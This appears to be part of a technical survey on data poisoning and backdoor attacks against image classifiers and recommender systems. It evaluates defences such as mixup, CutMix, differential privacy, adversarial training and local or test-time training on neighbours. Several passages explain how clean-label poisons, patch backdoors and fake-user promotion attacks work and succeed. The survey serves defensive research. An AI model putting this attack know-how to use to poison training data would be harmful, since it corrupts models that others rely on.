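*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) is the main test of mixing against poisoning. It used Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that was then among the strongest. The attacker picks one test image and a wrong class for it, then alters 1% of the training images (500 in CIFAR-10), changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes are designed so that a training step on the altered images moves the network in the same direction as a step towards the wrong class for the chosen image.

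Such an attack leaves the network's other predictions mostly unchanged. Borgnia and colleagues compare it to gerrymandering, because the network has to carve out a small, odd-shaped region around the chosen image. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions linearly between training examples, which should make such regions harder to form.

They also tested stronger augmentations and other kinds of augmentation. Four-way mixup blends four images with random weights. Cutout blacks out a random patch. CutMix fills the patch with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. In these tests, it chose from four cutouts. They compared these methods with DP-SGD, which limits the size of each training step's gradient and adds random noise to it.

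In each of 20 runs, Borgnia and colleagues chose a new image and a new wrong class, and trained a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) from scratch. The adaptive attacker prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
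| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| Four-way mixup | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77 | 86 | 91.33 |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1 | 40 | 81.62 |

The title's claim holds only for the weaker defences. Ordinary mixup lowers accuracy by just 0.58 percentage points, but the adaptive attack still succeeds in 72% of runs. Four-way mixup lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, and more than half of the adaptive attacks still succeed. MaxUp is the only augmentation that limits the adaptive attack to a 20% success rate, but it lowers accuracy by 6 points, raising the network's error rate from 7.9% to 14.0%. A more defensible claim is that augmentation offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD, since MaxUp has both a lower adaptive attack success rate and higher accuracy than the noisier DP-SGD setting.

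Some of the accuracy loss may be due to short training. The follow-up paper reports 40 epochs for this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that mixup gains more from longer training on ImageNet. Longer training might therefore reduce the accuracy lost to strong augmentations, but it would also give the network more time to learn from the poisoned examples.

With 20 runs, each run changes the success rate by five points. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44% for 4 successes in 20, and about 32% to 77% for 11 in 20. MaxUp's advantage over no defence is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of mixup, four-way mixup and CutMix against the adaptive attack could easily be. Some of the percentages cannot come from 20 yes-or-no results. In the follow-up paper the 72% appears as 72.73%, which would fit 8 successes in 11 runs, and 81.25% would fit 13 in 16.

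In the CutMix row, the adaptive attack did worse than the basic one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can't predict where the random patch will fall. But an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the basic attack, which succeeded 75% of the time. CutMix's attack success rate should therefore be taken as at least 75%, no better than mixup's 72%.

### Why CutMix stops a simple backdoor and mixup does not

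In their backdoor tests, Borgnia and colleagues stamped a 4 × 4 pixel patch on training images from one class. They put the same patch on test images from another class and counted how often the network assigned them to the first class. When they stamped every training image in the class, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. When they stamped a tenth of the class, the success rates fell to 57%, 42% and 23%.

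Those are averages of only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, repeated the test with 20 runs. With the whole class stamped, the attack's success rate was 98.3% without a defence, 99.8% with mixup and 14.1% with CutMix. With a tenth of the class stamped, the rates were 45.6%, 23.9% and 7.0%. The larger test confirms the pattern, and CutMix performed better in it than in the first test.

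Mixup fails when every image in a class has the patch, because blending scales the patch and the label by the same factor. If an image makes up 60% of a blend, its patch appears at 60% strength and its class gets 60% of the label. The patch still predicts the class perfectly, and its strength even indicates how much of the label to assign to that class.

CutMix breaks the link between the patch and its label. The patch covers only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, so covering 30% of a stamped image may hide the whole patch while keeping 70% of the label. Pasting 30% of a stamped image onto another picture may carry over the whole patch with only 30% of the label. The network then has to use the rest of the image to predict the label correctly.

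This also explains why CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% in the fully stamped case. Without CutMix, the network recognised one of the ten classes by the patch alone, so it failed on ordinary test images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set. The nine-point gain came from repairing this damage. When only a tenth of the class was stamped, the gain was about one point.

### What DP-InstaHide adds

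The 2021 paper also tests mixup and CutMix against other attacks. Either one cut the success rate of Poison Frogs, which places poisons next to the victim in embedding space, from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, which surrounds the victim with poisons, was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. Against two subtler backdoor attacks, mixup cut success from 60% to 20% and from 65% to 25%, and CutMix did slightly better. On ImageNet, Witches' Brew succeeded in nine of ten runs without a defence, five with mixup and three with four-way mixup. The attacker did not adapt to the defence in any of these tests, although adapting had made a large difference on CIFAR-10.

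The paper's main addition is a mathematical guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the output of a random procedure. If M(D) is the training set that the procedure makes from the data D, and D′ differs from D by one record, the condition for any set of outcomes U is

$$P[M(D)\in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in U]$$

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. DP-InstaHide averages k examples with equal weights and adds random noise of scale σ, drawn from a Laplace distribution, to every coordinate. For T blends made from n examples, the theorem gives

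$$\varepsilon = T\log\!\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\big)\right) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

in units where the coordinates of any two examples differ by at most 1 in total. An earlier theorem by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) turns this into protection against poisoning. Let the attacker's cost be a non-negative measure of how far the model is from what he wants. By altering l records, he cannot bring its expected value below e^(−lε) times the value on clean data.

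With n = T = 50,000, k = 4 and σ = 1, ε is 1.14. One poison then cannot reduce the attacker's expected cost below 32% of its clean value, which is a meaningful limit. With 500 poisons, as in the Witches' Brew experiments, the factor is e^(−568), which is effectively zero. The theorem therefore gives no assurance at that scale, even with noise as large as the whole spread of the data. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works better in practice than the theory implies, and attribute this to the guarantee covering the worst case.

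They also state that k-way mixing makes the privacy guarantee at least k times stronger. That is true of the simple bound T/(kσ), but the exact expression gives a smaller improvement. In the example, ε falls from 1.72 without mixing to 1.14 with four-way mixing, a factor of 1.5. Averaging four images divides each one's influence on a blend by four, but it also puts each image into about four times as many blends.

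In tests, adding Laplace noise of scale 16/255 to MaxUp completely stopped the adaptive form of Witches' Brew. The claim about accuracy weakened from no trade-off in the 2020 title to a "small accuracy trade-off" in the 2021 abstract.

### Mixing ratings, records and embeddings in recommenders

All of the poisoning tests above used images, which suit blending because every pixel has a value. A user's row in a ratings table is mostly empty, and programs often store an empty cell as zero. Suppose one user gave film A five stars and has not seen film B, while another gave film B four stars and has not seen film A. An equal blend of the two rows gives film A 2.5 stars and film B 2. Both films now have poor ratings, although the only user who rated each one liked it, because the missing ratings were averaged in as zeros.

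Averaging only the films that both users rated avoids this but leaves very little to average. In MovieLens 1M, where 4.5% of the cells are filled, two users who rated films at random would share about 7 or 8 of the 3,706 films. The real overlap is larger because many people watch the same popular films, but those are not the items that attackers usually promote.

Clicks and purchases blend more sensibly, since half a click can represent a weak sign of interest. But mixing a fake user with an honest one produces a half-strength vote for the target item from a profile that looks half honest. A fake account has the most influence over users it resembles, so looking more like an honest user could make the weakened vote more effective. This argument is based on how the models work, not on experimental results.

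Mixing does improve accuracy in some recommenders with sparse inputs. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Factorization Machines via Saliency-Guided Mixup*, applied it to factorisation machines, which predict from a long list of features such as user, item and time of day. The model gives each feature j a weight w_j and a vector v_j, and scores a record by

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} (v_j^\top v_k)\,x_j x_k$$

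Most of the x values are zero here as well, but a zero in a user column correctly indicates that the record belongs to someone else. Blending two records therefore doesn't invent an opinion the way blending two rows of ratings does. It also combines features that never occurred together in the data, such as one person and another person's purchase, and lets the model learn from the combination.

MixFM adds blended records to the original ones. This raised AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. Averaged over 30 runs, AUC rose from 0.9653 to 0.9784 on records of app use and from 0.9446 to 0.9508 on MovieLens data, with gains of 0.005 to 0.011 on three Amazon datasets. Duplicating original records did not give the same improvement, so the gain doesn't come just from having more rows. A second version, SMFM, makes ten candidate blends for each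 chosen record and keeps the one to which the model's loss is most sensitive. It raised AUC further on all five datasets.

Wu and colleagues call adding these blends "poisoning" the data, but they did not test an attack. The feature that helps accuracy could help an attacker. Suppose MixFM blends a fake user's purchase of the target item, weighted at 60%, with an honest user's purchase of something else, weighted at 40%. Both records are positive, so the blend's label is fully positive. The blend also pairs the honest user with the target item, with an interaction weight of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Training on it would directly teach the model that the honest user likes the target item, so mixing would spread the false record to a real customer instead of diluting it.

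Blending embeddings avoids the problem of empty cells, because every entry in an embedding has a value. *MixRec* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) blends each user's embedding with that of another user in the same training batch, and does the same for items. It also averages the whole batch with random weights. The training loss pulls a user's embedding towards its own two-way blend and pushes it away from other users and from the batch averages. This gives the model an extra training signal when a user has few interactions.

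On four datasets, MixRec found more of the items that users had really chosen than any of 20 competing methods, with top-20 recall between 1.5% and 5% higher, in relative terms, than the best competitor on each dataset. It also did well on training time and on accuracy for users with short histories. Zhang and Zhang did not add fake users or false records, so its resistance to poisoning is hard to guess from these results. The embeddings it blends already reflect any false interactions in the data, and the main part of its loss still uses each recorded interaction unmixed.

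## Adversarial training on the worst point near each user

VRM and mixup both average the loss over points around the training examples. Adversarial training uses the largest loss within a given distance of each example:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The shift δ can point in any direction but can't be longer than ε. The points it can reach are artificial, like those in a vicinity.

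For the steep and shallow lines in the earlier example, the average squared errors over points 0.5 to either side were 2 and 1.25. The worst squared errors within that distance are 4 and 2.25, so the shallow line is better on both criteria.

The difference between the average and worst case grows with the number of dimensions. In a linear model with weights w, the worst shift of length ε is parallel to w and changes the prediction by ε‖w‖. A random shift of the same length is mostly perpendicular to w, so in d dimensions it typically changes the prediction by only ε‖w‖/√d. With 64 dimensions, the worst shift changes the prediction eight times as much as a typical random one.

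He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, found a similar contrast in a real recommender. They trained matrix factorisation on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, and then shifted the learned embeddings. Random shifts of length 0.4 lowered a ranking accuracy score by 1.6%, while shifts of the same length chosen to do damage lowered it by 21.2%.

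### One training step of Adversarial Personalized Ranking

A recommender's input is a pair of identity numbers, and changing a user's number just gives a different user. He and colleagues therefore shift the embeddings. Their method, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), starts from a standard ranking loss called BPR. For a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not choose, the loss is

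$$\ell(u,i,j) = -\ln s(z), \qquad z = p_u^\top(q_i - q_j), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is small when the chosen item scores well above the other one. APR adds a second copy of the loss, computed at the worst shift of the embeddings:

$$L_{\text{APR}}(\Theta) = L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)$$

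Θ stands for all the embeddings, and λ is the weight of the second copy. The maximum has no simple formula, so APR approximates it by moving each embedding a distance ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

Suppose the user is at (0.6, 0.8), the chosen item at (1, 1) and the other item at (0.4, 0.2). The difference in scores, z, is 1 and the loss is 0.31. With ε = 0.2, the program moves the user to (0.48, 0.64), the chosen item to (0.88, 0.84) and the other item to (0.52, 0.36). This reduces z to 0.48 and raises the loss to 0.48.

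The program then calculates how to change the original embeddings to reduce both losses. The ordinary loss pulls the chosen item towards the user with strength 0.27. With λ = 1, the shifted copy adds 0.31, for a total of 0.57 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). The program applies this update to the original embeddings, discards the shifts and draws another example. He and colleagues start with a model already trained with BPR because they see no use for the shifts until the model starts to overfit.

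APR improved accuracy by a relative 11.2% on average over plain BPR on data from Yelp, Pinterest and Gowalla. These were ordinary accuracy tests, and APR was meant to reduce overfitting. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) compare the shifts to the changes a platform makes when it updates its model for new users or products, and stress that they do not represent an intruder altering the model. They also found that shifts computed in several small steps do more damage than APR's single step, even when the total size is the same, so APR trains against shifts milder than the true worst case.

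### Why false records are a different problem

A fake user's records enter both parts of APR's loss. If the user in the example is fake and the chosen item is the attacker's target, plain BPR pulls the target towards the fake user with a strength of 0.27, and APR with a strength of 0.57. The target's score therefore also rises more under APR for real users who resemble the fake one. APR also strengthens the effect of honest records, but an unpopular target has few of them.

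The item j offers little protection either. The Gowalla data contain about a million records and 41,000 items, so if the program draws one j at random for each record, it draws a given item about 25 times per pass. If 300 fake users click on the target item, it is the chosen item 300 times in the same pass. Most of the training on the target item therefore raises its score.

APR also stabilises the model around whatever solution the training data produce. If the data are poisoned, that solution may already recommend the target item, and small shifts in the embeddings won't undo that. The poison could also have moved the target's embedding much further than ε.

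APR may still be useful as a defence, because poison can only affect recommendations through the learned embeddings, and a model that overfits less may pick up fewer of the false patterns. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tries to prove that adversarial training helps with poisoned data as well as clean data.

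The proof concerns a recommender with a single item, which each user either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1). The users' embeddings form two Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of zero, one for each opinion. The item's embedding starts as the average of the users' embeddings, with the signs reversed for embeddings of users who dislike the item. The model predicts "like" when the dot product of the user and item embeddings is positive. An attacker can add fake users, whose coordinates must stay within a fixed limit.

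Zhang and colleagues first train this model in the ordinary way for some number of epochs. They then prove that one more epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower probability of error for a real user than one more ordinary epoch. The result holds with or without fake users, provided that the two clouds are far apart compared with their spread and that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|,\|\bar u\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

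Here u is the user's embedding, ū is the centre of the "like" cloud, and η is the learning rate. Two further theorems limit how much the error can fall from one epoch to the next. Both the upper and the lower limits rise with

$$\Psi = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\eta\lambda\varepsilon/\|u\|}\cdot\frac{C}{\|u\|}$$

where C is the same for all users in a given epoch. The numerator suggests that part of the advantage has little to do with adversarial shifts. When ε is close to zero, APR's loss is simply 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, which is equivalent to taking larger training steps. With η = 0.01, λ = 1, ε = 1 and an embedding of length 2, the numerator doubles Ψ, while the denominator raises it by only 0.5%.

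The theorems are even less informative about promotion attacks. With only one item, there is no ranking in which a target item could move up, and lower overall error doesn't rule out a higher target hit ratio. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive and plan to relax them.

### Shifts of different sizes for different users

APR uses the same ε for every user. A large ε can spoil recommendations for users whom an attack would never have reached, while a small one may not protect the rest. Earlier in 2024, the same six researchers had proposed Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT) to address this problem (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the Shortest Plank*). To see which users an attack affects, they first poisoned the Gowalla data, trained recommenders for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs whether a target item was in each user's top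 50. Most users never had one there, and almost none had one at every check.

They then compared these results with each user's training loss, which is low when the model closely fits the user's recorded choices. For LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the links between users and items, users with low losses were more likely to be affected. Their explanation is that a model which closely fits a user's history also learns the misleading links that fake users create.

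VAT is meant to give these closely fitted users larger shifts. It sets the maximum size for user u by comparing the user's loss L_u with the average loss L̄:

$$\varepsilon_u = \rho\; s\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

Here ρ is a common scale and s is the S-shaped function from the BPR loss. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues describe. A user with half the average loss gets a shift of 0.12ρ, and a user with twice the average gets 0.73ρ. Reversing the sign inside s would not fully fix this, because the largest shifts would then go to users just below the average loss rather than those with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, which should show the rule they used.

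PamaCF, the method in the NeurIPS paper, shifts longer user embeddings further, on the theory that they can tolerate a larger shift.

### Results on attack success and accuracy

The researchers tested VAT and PamaCF on Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND, a news dataset. They chose five target items that were in nobody's top 50 recommendations before the attack, and set the attack budget at 1%. Fake users pair the targets with random items in the random attack and with popular items in the bandwagon attack. The DP and Rev attacks use optimisation to design the fake users' histories. The table gives the target hit ratio (HR@50) for matrix factorisation as a percentage of eligible users.

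| Data and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
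| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |

These attacks reached very few users. On Gowalla, which has 29,858 users, the Rev attack put each target item into the top 50 for about 73 users, and VAT reduced that to about 31. Against the random attack, VAT reduced the number from about 44 to 36, which is within the variation between runs. The attacks were more effective against LightGCN. On Yelp2018, the Rev attack reached 1.76% of users without a defence, 1.14% with APR and 0.93% with VAT.

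On Gowalla, APR made three of the four attacks more successful, although its results varied a lot between runs. The evidence of increased vulnerability is stronger for SharpCF, a refinement of APR from *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023). SharpCF made all four attacks on Gowalla more successful, and under the DP attack the increase from 0.201% to 0.303% was several times the variation between runs. Both methods also improved clean accuracy, so higher accuracy does not imply better protection.

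Zhang and colleagues report that VAT lowers the target hit ratio by 21.53% on average compared with the best competing defence in each test. The 22 comparisons in their results average to that figure only if the two that VAT lost count as zero. Counting them as losses lowers the average to about 18%. For PamaCF, the corresponding figure is 44.92% in the paper's introduction and 49.92% in its results section.

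The accuracy results are more consistent. With unpoisoned training data, the top-20 accuracy score of matrix factorisation on Gowalla was 11.4% without a defence, 13.1% with APR, 13.4% with VAT and 13.5% with PamaCF. VAT raised it from 3.8% to 4.1% on Yelp2018 and from 1.20% to 1.26% on MIND. VAT also scored higher than the undefended model under every attack in the main tests of matrix factorisation. So these defences do not appear to reduce accuracy when there is no attack, though APR achieved most of the gain that VAT did on Gowalla.

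Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against one adaptive attack, a version of DP adjusted to the defence, on Gowalla with matrix factorisation. With VAT, the target hit ratio was 0.033% under this attack and 0.028% under ordinary DP. The best competing defence had a ratio of 0.049% under adaptive attack. The adaptive version was slightly more successful against VAT than ordinary DP, so the paper's statement that VAT does better against it is true only of VAT's lead over competing defences. They did not adapt the Rev attack, which they say depends too closely on the loss function.

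### PamaCF against Sharpness-Aware Poisoning

Xie, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) independently tested PamaCF against their newer attack technique, SharpAP, in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. They added SharpAP to three existing attacks and ran each on MovieLens 1M against two recommenders, BPR matrix factorisation and LightGCN. They did not test APR or VAT. Their hit ratio is the share of real users with at least one of five target items in the top 10, so their numbers are not comparable with those in the table.

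Against BPR, the Rev attack had a hit ratio of 1.25% without a defence. SharpAP raised it to 1.81%, and PamaCF reduced that to 1.46%. Against LightGCN, the three figures were 1.86%, 2.59% and 2.16%. PamaCF gave a lower hit ratio than the other two defences in all six tests of SharpAP, but in five of them the hit ratio was still higher than for the original attack with no defence.

These figures understate PamaCF's effect, because some target items were already in users' top 10 before the attack. Xie and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the plain Rev attack raised the hit ratio by 16% for BPR and 22% for LightGCN, which implies hit ratios of roughly 1.08% and 1.52% before the attack. If PamaCF leaves those values unchanged, it removed about half of the hits that SharpAP added for BPR and about 40% of those it added for LightGCN.

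In a second set of tests, the attacker tried to promote items to women but not to men. With SharpAP added to the Rev attack, the difference between the two groups' hit ratios was 3.6 percentage points for BPR and 6.3 for LightGCN. PamaCF reduced these to 2.3 and 5.2. In all these tests, the attacker knew the real users' data but not the recommender, and did not tailor the attack to PamaCF, so an adaptive attack might be more effective.

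### Does a closer fit make users more vulnerable?

In the VAT paper, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on users whom the model fitted more closely. This seems to count against neighbourhood-focused training, because fine-tuning on a user's nearest neighbours is meant to fit the model more closely to that part of the data.

But their finding is a correlation between users, and a close fit may not be the cause. Users with mainstream tastes are probably easier to fit, and they may also resemble the fake users in a bandwagon attack, who click on popular items. In that case the resemblance would expose them to the attack, and the low loss would be a side effect. Losses also generally fall during training, so if a close fit were the cause, one would expect users to become affected and stay affected, but the checks during training found that most affected users switched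 back and forth several times. VAT's success doesn't show that a close fit is the cause either, because there is doubt about its formula, and PamaCF achieved lower target hit ratios without using the loss.

The effect of fine-tuning on a user's neighbours also depends on how many of them are fake. If fake users make up 1% of all accounts but none of the user's 50 nearest neighbours, fitting those neighbours more closely should weaken the attack. If five of the 50 are fake, their share is 10%, and the same fine-tuning could strengthen the attack.

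An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train one recommender on poisoned data, then fine-tune a copy for each user on that user's nearest neighbours. They would repeat this after removing the fake users, which are known in an experiment, from the neighbourhood. A third version would use randomly chosen users, with the same share of fakes as the whole dataset. After different numbers of fine-tuning steps, they would record each user's loss and whether a target item had entered the top 50, comparing users with similar starting losses and numbers of interactions.

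If the target hit ratio rises with more steps only when fake users are among the neighbours, a close fit is dangerous only when the neighbourhood contains fakes. If the ratio also rises after the fakes are removed, fine-tuning must be amplifying what the model already learned from them, and cleaning the neighbourhood would not be enough.

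## Training on the nearest neighbours of each query

VRM, mixup and adversarial training create artificial points around the training examples and fit one model to everyone's data. Local training fits a separate model for each query (a case that needs a prediction), using only the query's neighbourhood, the k real examples closest to it. A false record outside the neighbourhood has no effect on a model trained from scratch on the neighbours, but one inside it has more influence than in ordinary training because it is one of k examples instead of one of all n.

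Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, class training on a query's neighbours as lazy learning, in which the program delays training until it receives the query. Statisticians were fitting lines to nearby points in the 1970s, usually giving closer points more weight instead of using only the k nearest. Bottou and Vapnik (1992), in *Local Learning Algorithms*, applied the idea to neural networks, eight years before Vapnik's chapter on VRM.

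### Local learning on handwritten digits

Bottou and Vapnik worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where researchers were building networks to read handwritten postcodes. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) reports that the two had noticed that these networks did badly on rare, untypical digits. They attributed this to capacity, roughly the number of free parameters in a model. A single network has too much capacity where examples are rare, so it memorises them, and too little where examples are plentiful.

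Their remedy began with a network trained on all the images in the usual way. For each new digit, the program looked up the k closest training images and trained a small linear classifier on them alone. The classifier did not work on raw pixels. Its inputs were the values in the network's last layer but one, which serve as an embedding z of the image. For a query x₀ with neighbourhood N_k(x₀), the training problem is

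$$w(x_0) = \arg\min_{w}\ \sum_{j\in N_k(x_0)} \ell(w\cdot z_j,\, y_j) + g\,\|w\|^2$$

After classifying the digit, the program discarded w and started again for the next one. The penalty g‖w‖² limits the classifier's capacity and has the same form as the penalty that Gaussian vicinities produce in ridge regression. Bottou and Vapnik chose k and g by cross-validation.

In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that local learning reached an error rate of 3.3% on the laboratory's postcode data, better than any earlier system. The method was slow, and three months later a colleague reached 2.5% with a different technique. The test set had only 2,007 digits, so 3.3% is about 66 mistakes, and LeCun and colleagues were uneasy about comparing error rates on so few digits. The laboratory had also removed the worst of the badly cut digits from the training data, so the result doesn't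 show how local learning performs with bad training examples.

On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, local learning did not improve the error rate of LeNet 4, a larger network than the one it had originally improved. The rate was 1.1% with or without it. Local learning did reduce the number of digits that had to be left to a person. To reach a 0.5% error rate on the remaining digits, LeNet 4 had to reject 1.8% of the test images, while the version with local learning had to reject 1.4%. But local learning took about 2 seconds per digit instead of 0.03, and it needed 12 megabytes of memory instead of 0.07 because it had to keep the training images.

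The MNIST result fits the view that local learning mainly corrects a mismatch between a network's capacity and its data. LeCun and colleagues had designed LeNet 4 to suit the larger dataset, leaving a smaller mismatch to correct.

### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

Vapnik and Bottou developed a theory of the method in *Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation* (1993). They extended structural risk minimisation, the principle of matching a model's capacity to the amount of data, to local risk minimisation, which selects both the model's capacity and the size of the neighbourhood.

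A larger k averages out more label noise but uses examples farther from the query. Suppose that labels scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, and that the local model simply averages the neighbours' labels. The standard deviation of the average is 0.5 with 4 neighbours and 0.1 with 100. But if the examples are evenly spaced along a line, 100 neighbours reach about 25 times as far from the query as 4 do, and the right answer may be different there. A local model that fits a sloping line can follow such a change, so it remains accurate over a wider area than an average, but it has more parameters and so needs more examples. When k equals n, the method is the same as ordinary training.

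*Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) revives the method by training a deep neural network on each query's k nearest neighbours. It argues that no fixed k suits every query, because the best value depends on how smooth the true function is near the query. One of its test cases is the Doppler function, a curve whose waves become narrower towards one end. A neighbourhood large enough to average out noise on the broad waves would cover several narrow ones.

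Poisoning also affects the choice of k. With k = 5, three fake users are enough to outnumber the honest ones in a neighbourhood, while with k = 100 it takes 51. But a neighbourhood of 100 is more likely to include a group of fakes some distance from the query. The value of k that gives the best accuracy on clean data may not be the one that best resists an attack.

### One false point and three ways to fit a line

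This small example compares ERM, VRM and local training. The model is a line through the origin, y = wx. The three honest points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the right slope is 1. An attacker adds a fourth point at (3, −3).

The slope with the lowest squared error is

$$w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

With all four points, ERM gives a slope of (1 + 4 + 9 − 9)/(1 + 4 + 9 + 9) = 5/23, or 0.22. Gaussian vicinities with a variance of σ² add σ² to the denominator for each point, so σ² = 1 gives a slope of 5/27, or 0.19. VRM shrinks all slopes towards zero, and the false point had already pulled this one too low, so VRM's slope is slightly further from the right one than ERM's.

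Local training with k = 2 gives different slopes for different queries. At x = 1, the nearest points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the slope is 5/5 = 1. At x = 3, they are (3, 3) and (3, −3), which cancel out and give a slope of 0.

| Method | Slope at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 1 (right answer 1) | Slope at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 3 (right answer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all four points | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
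| VRM, σ² = 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Two nearest points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Local training fully corrects the prediction at x = 1 but gives a worse prediction than ERM at x = 3. At x = 2, the result depends on how the program breaks a tie, because (2, 2) is the nearest point and the other three are all one unit away. If the program picks either correct point, the slope is 1. If it picks the false one, the slope is −5/13, or about −0.38.

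Queries far from the false points stay protected no matter how many the attacker adds at the same place. With ten copies of (3, −3), the ERM slope is −0.73, while the local slope at x = 1 is still 1.

The position of the false point matters as much as the number of copies. Least squares gives more weight to points far from zero, so (3, −3) damages the ERM fit unusually badly. If the attacker instead puts a single false point at (1, −1), the ERM slope is still nearly right, at 13/15, or 0.87. But the two nearest points to x = 1 are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the local slope there is 0. The false point hardly changes the pooled model but ruins the local prediction for the query beside it. Local training thus helps most against an attacker who did not expect it, or who could not get close to the intended victim. In a recommender, a fake user can get close by copying its victims' tastes.

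### Fine-tuning a language model for each query

Training a large network from scratch for every query would be far too slow. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) instead start from a trained language model and slightly adjust all its weights for each piece of text.

The neighbours come from the Pile, a collection of text in 22 parts that includes web pages, program code, books and emails. A separate model turned each of its 210 million training sequences into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The resulting index and the text take up 2.1 terabytes and run on 180 servers. For each test sequence, the system computes an embedding and retrieves the 50 training sequences with the closest embeddings, which takes 1.35 seconds on average. It then trains the language model on these neighbours from nearest to farthest, taking one gradient step on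 each, or one per chunk of text if the neighbour is long. After measuring how well the adjusted model predicts the test sequence, the system restores the original weights before the next query.

Training on the neighbours from farthest to nearest gave much worse results than training from nearest to farthest. Hardt and Sun suggest that a large first step on the nearest neighbour puts the model in a better position for the steps that follow.

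The line example shows how this differs from a full local fit. One gradient step on a point (x, y) changes the slope by

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\,x\,(y - wx)$$

For a query at x = 1 with γ = 0.1, fine-tuning starts from the poisoned ERM slope of 0.22. The step on (1, 1) raises the slope to 0.30, and the step on (2, 2) raises it to 0.58. This is a clear improvement, but much of the damage from the distant false point remains because fine-tuning builds on what the pooled model has learned. At x = 3, where the two neighbours contradict each other, the final slope is about −0.81 if the false point comes last and 0.81 if it comes first.

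Hardt and Sun measured success in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower values are better. For GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the figure for the whole Pile fell from 1.07 to 0.85. The improvement was greatest on GitHub code, from 1.95 to 0.51, and Enron emails, from 1.44 to 0.72. General web pages improved only from 0.96 to 0.88, and results on one collection of books got slightly worse. For the smaller GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 20 neighbours were enough for most of the gain.

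Other uses of the same neighbours helped less. Adding their text to the model's input gave 1.06 on the whole Pile, and mixing the model's predictions with word frequencies from the neighbours gave 0.99. The first comparison is a little unfair, because methods that add retrieved text to the input usually train the model to use it, and Hardt and Sun lacked the resources to do so.

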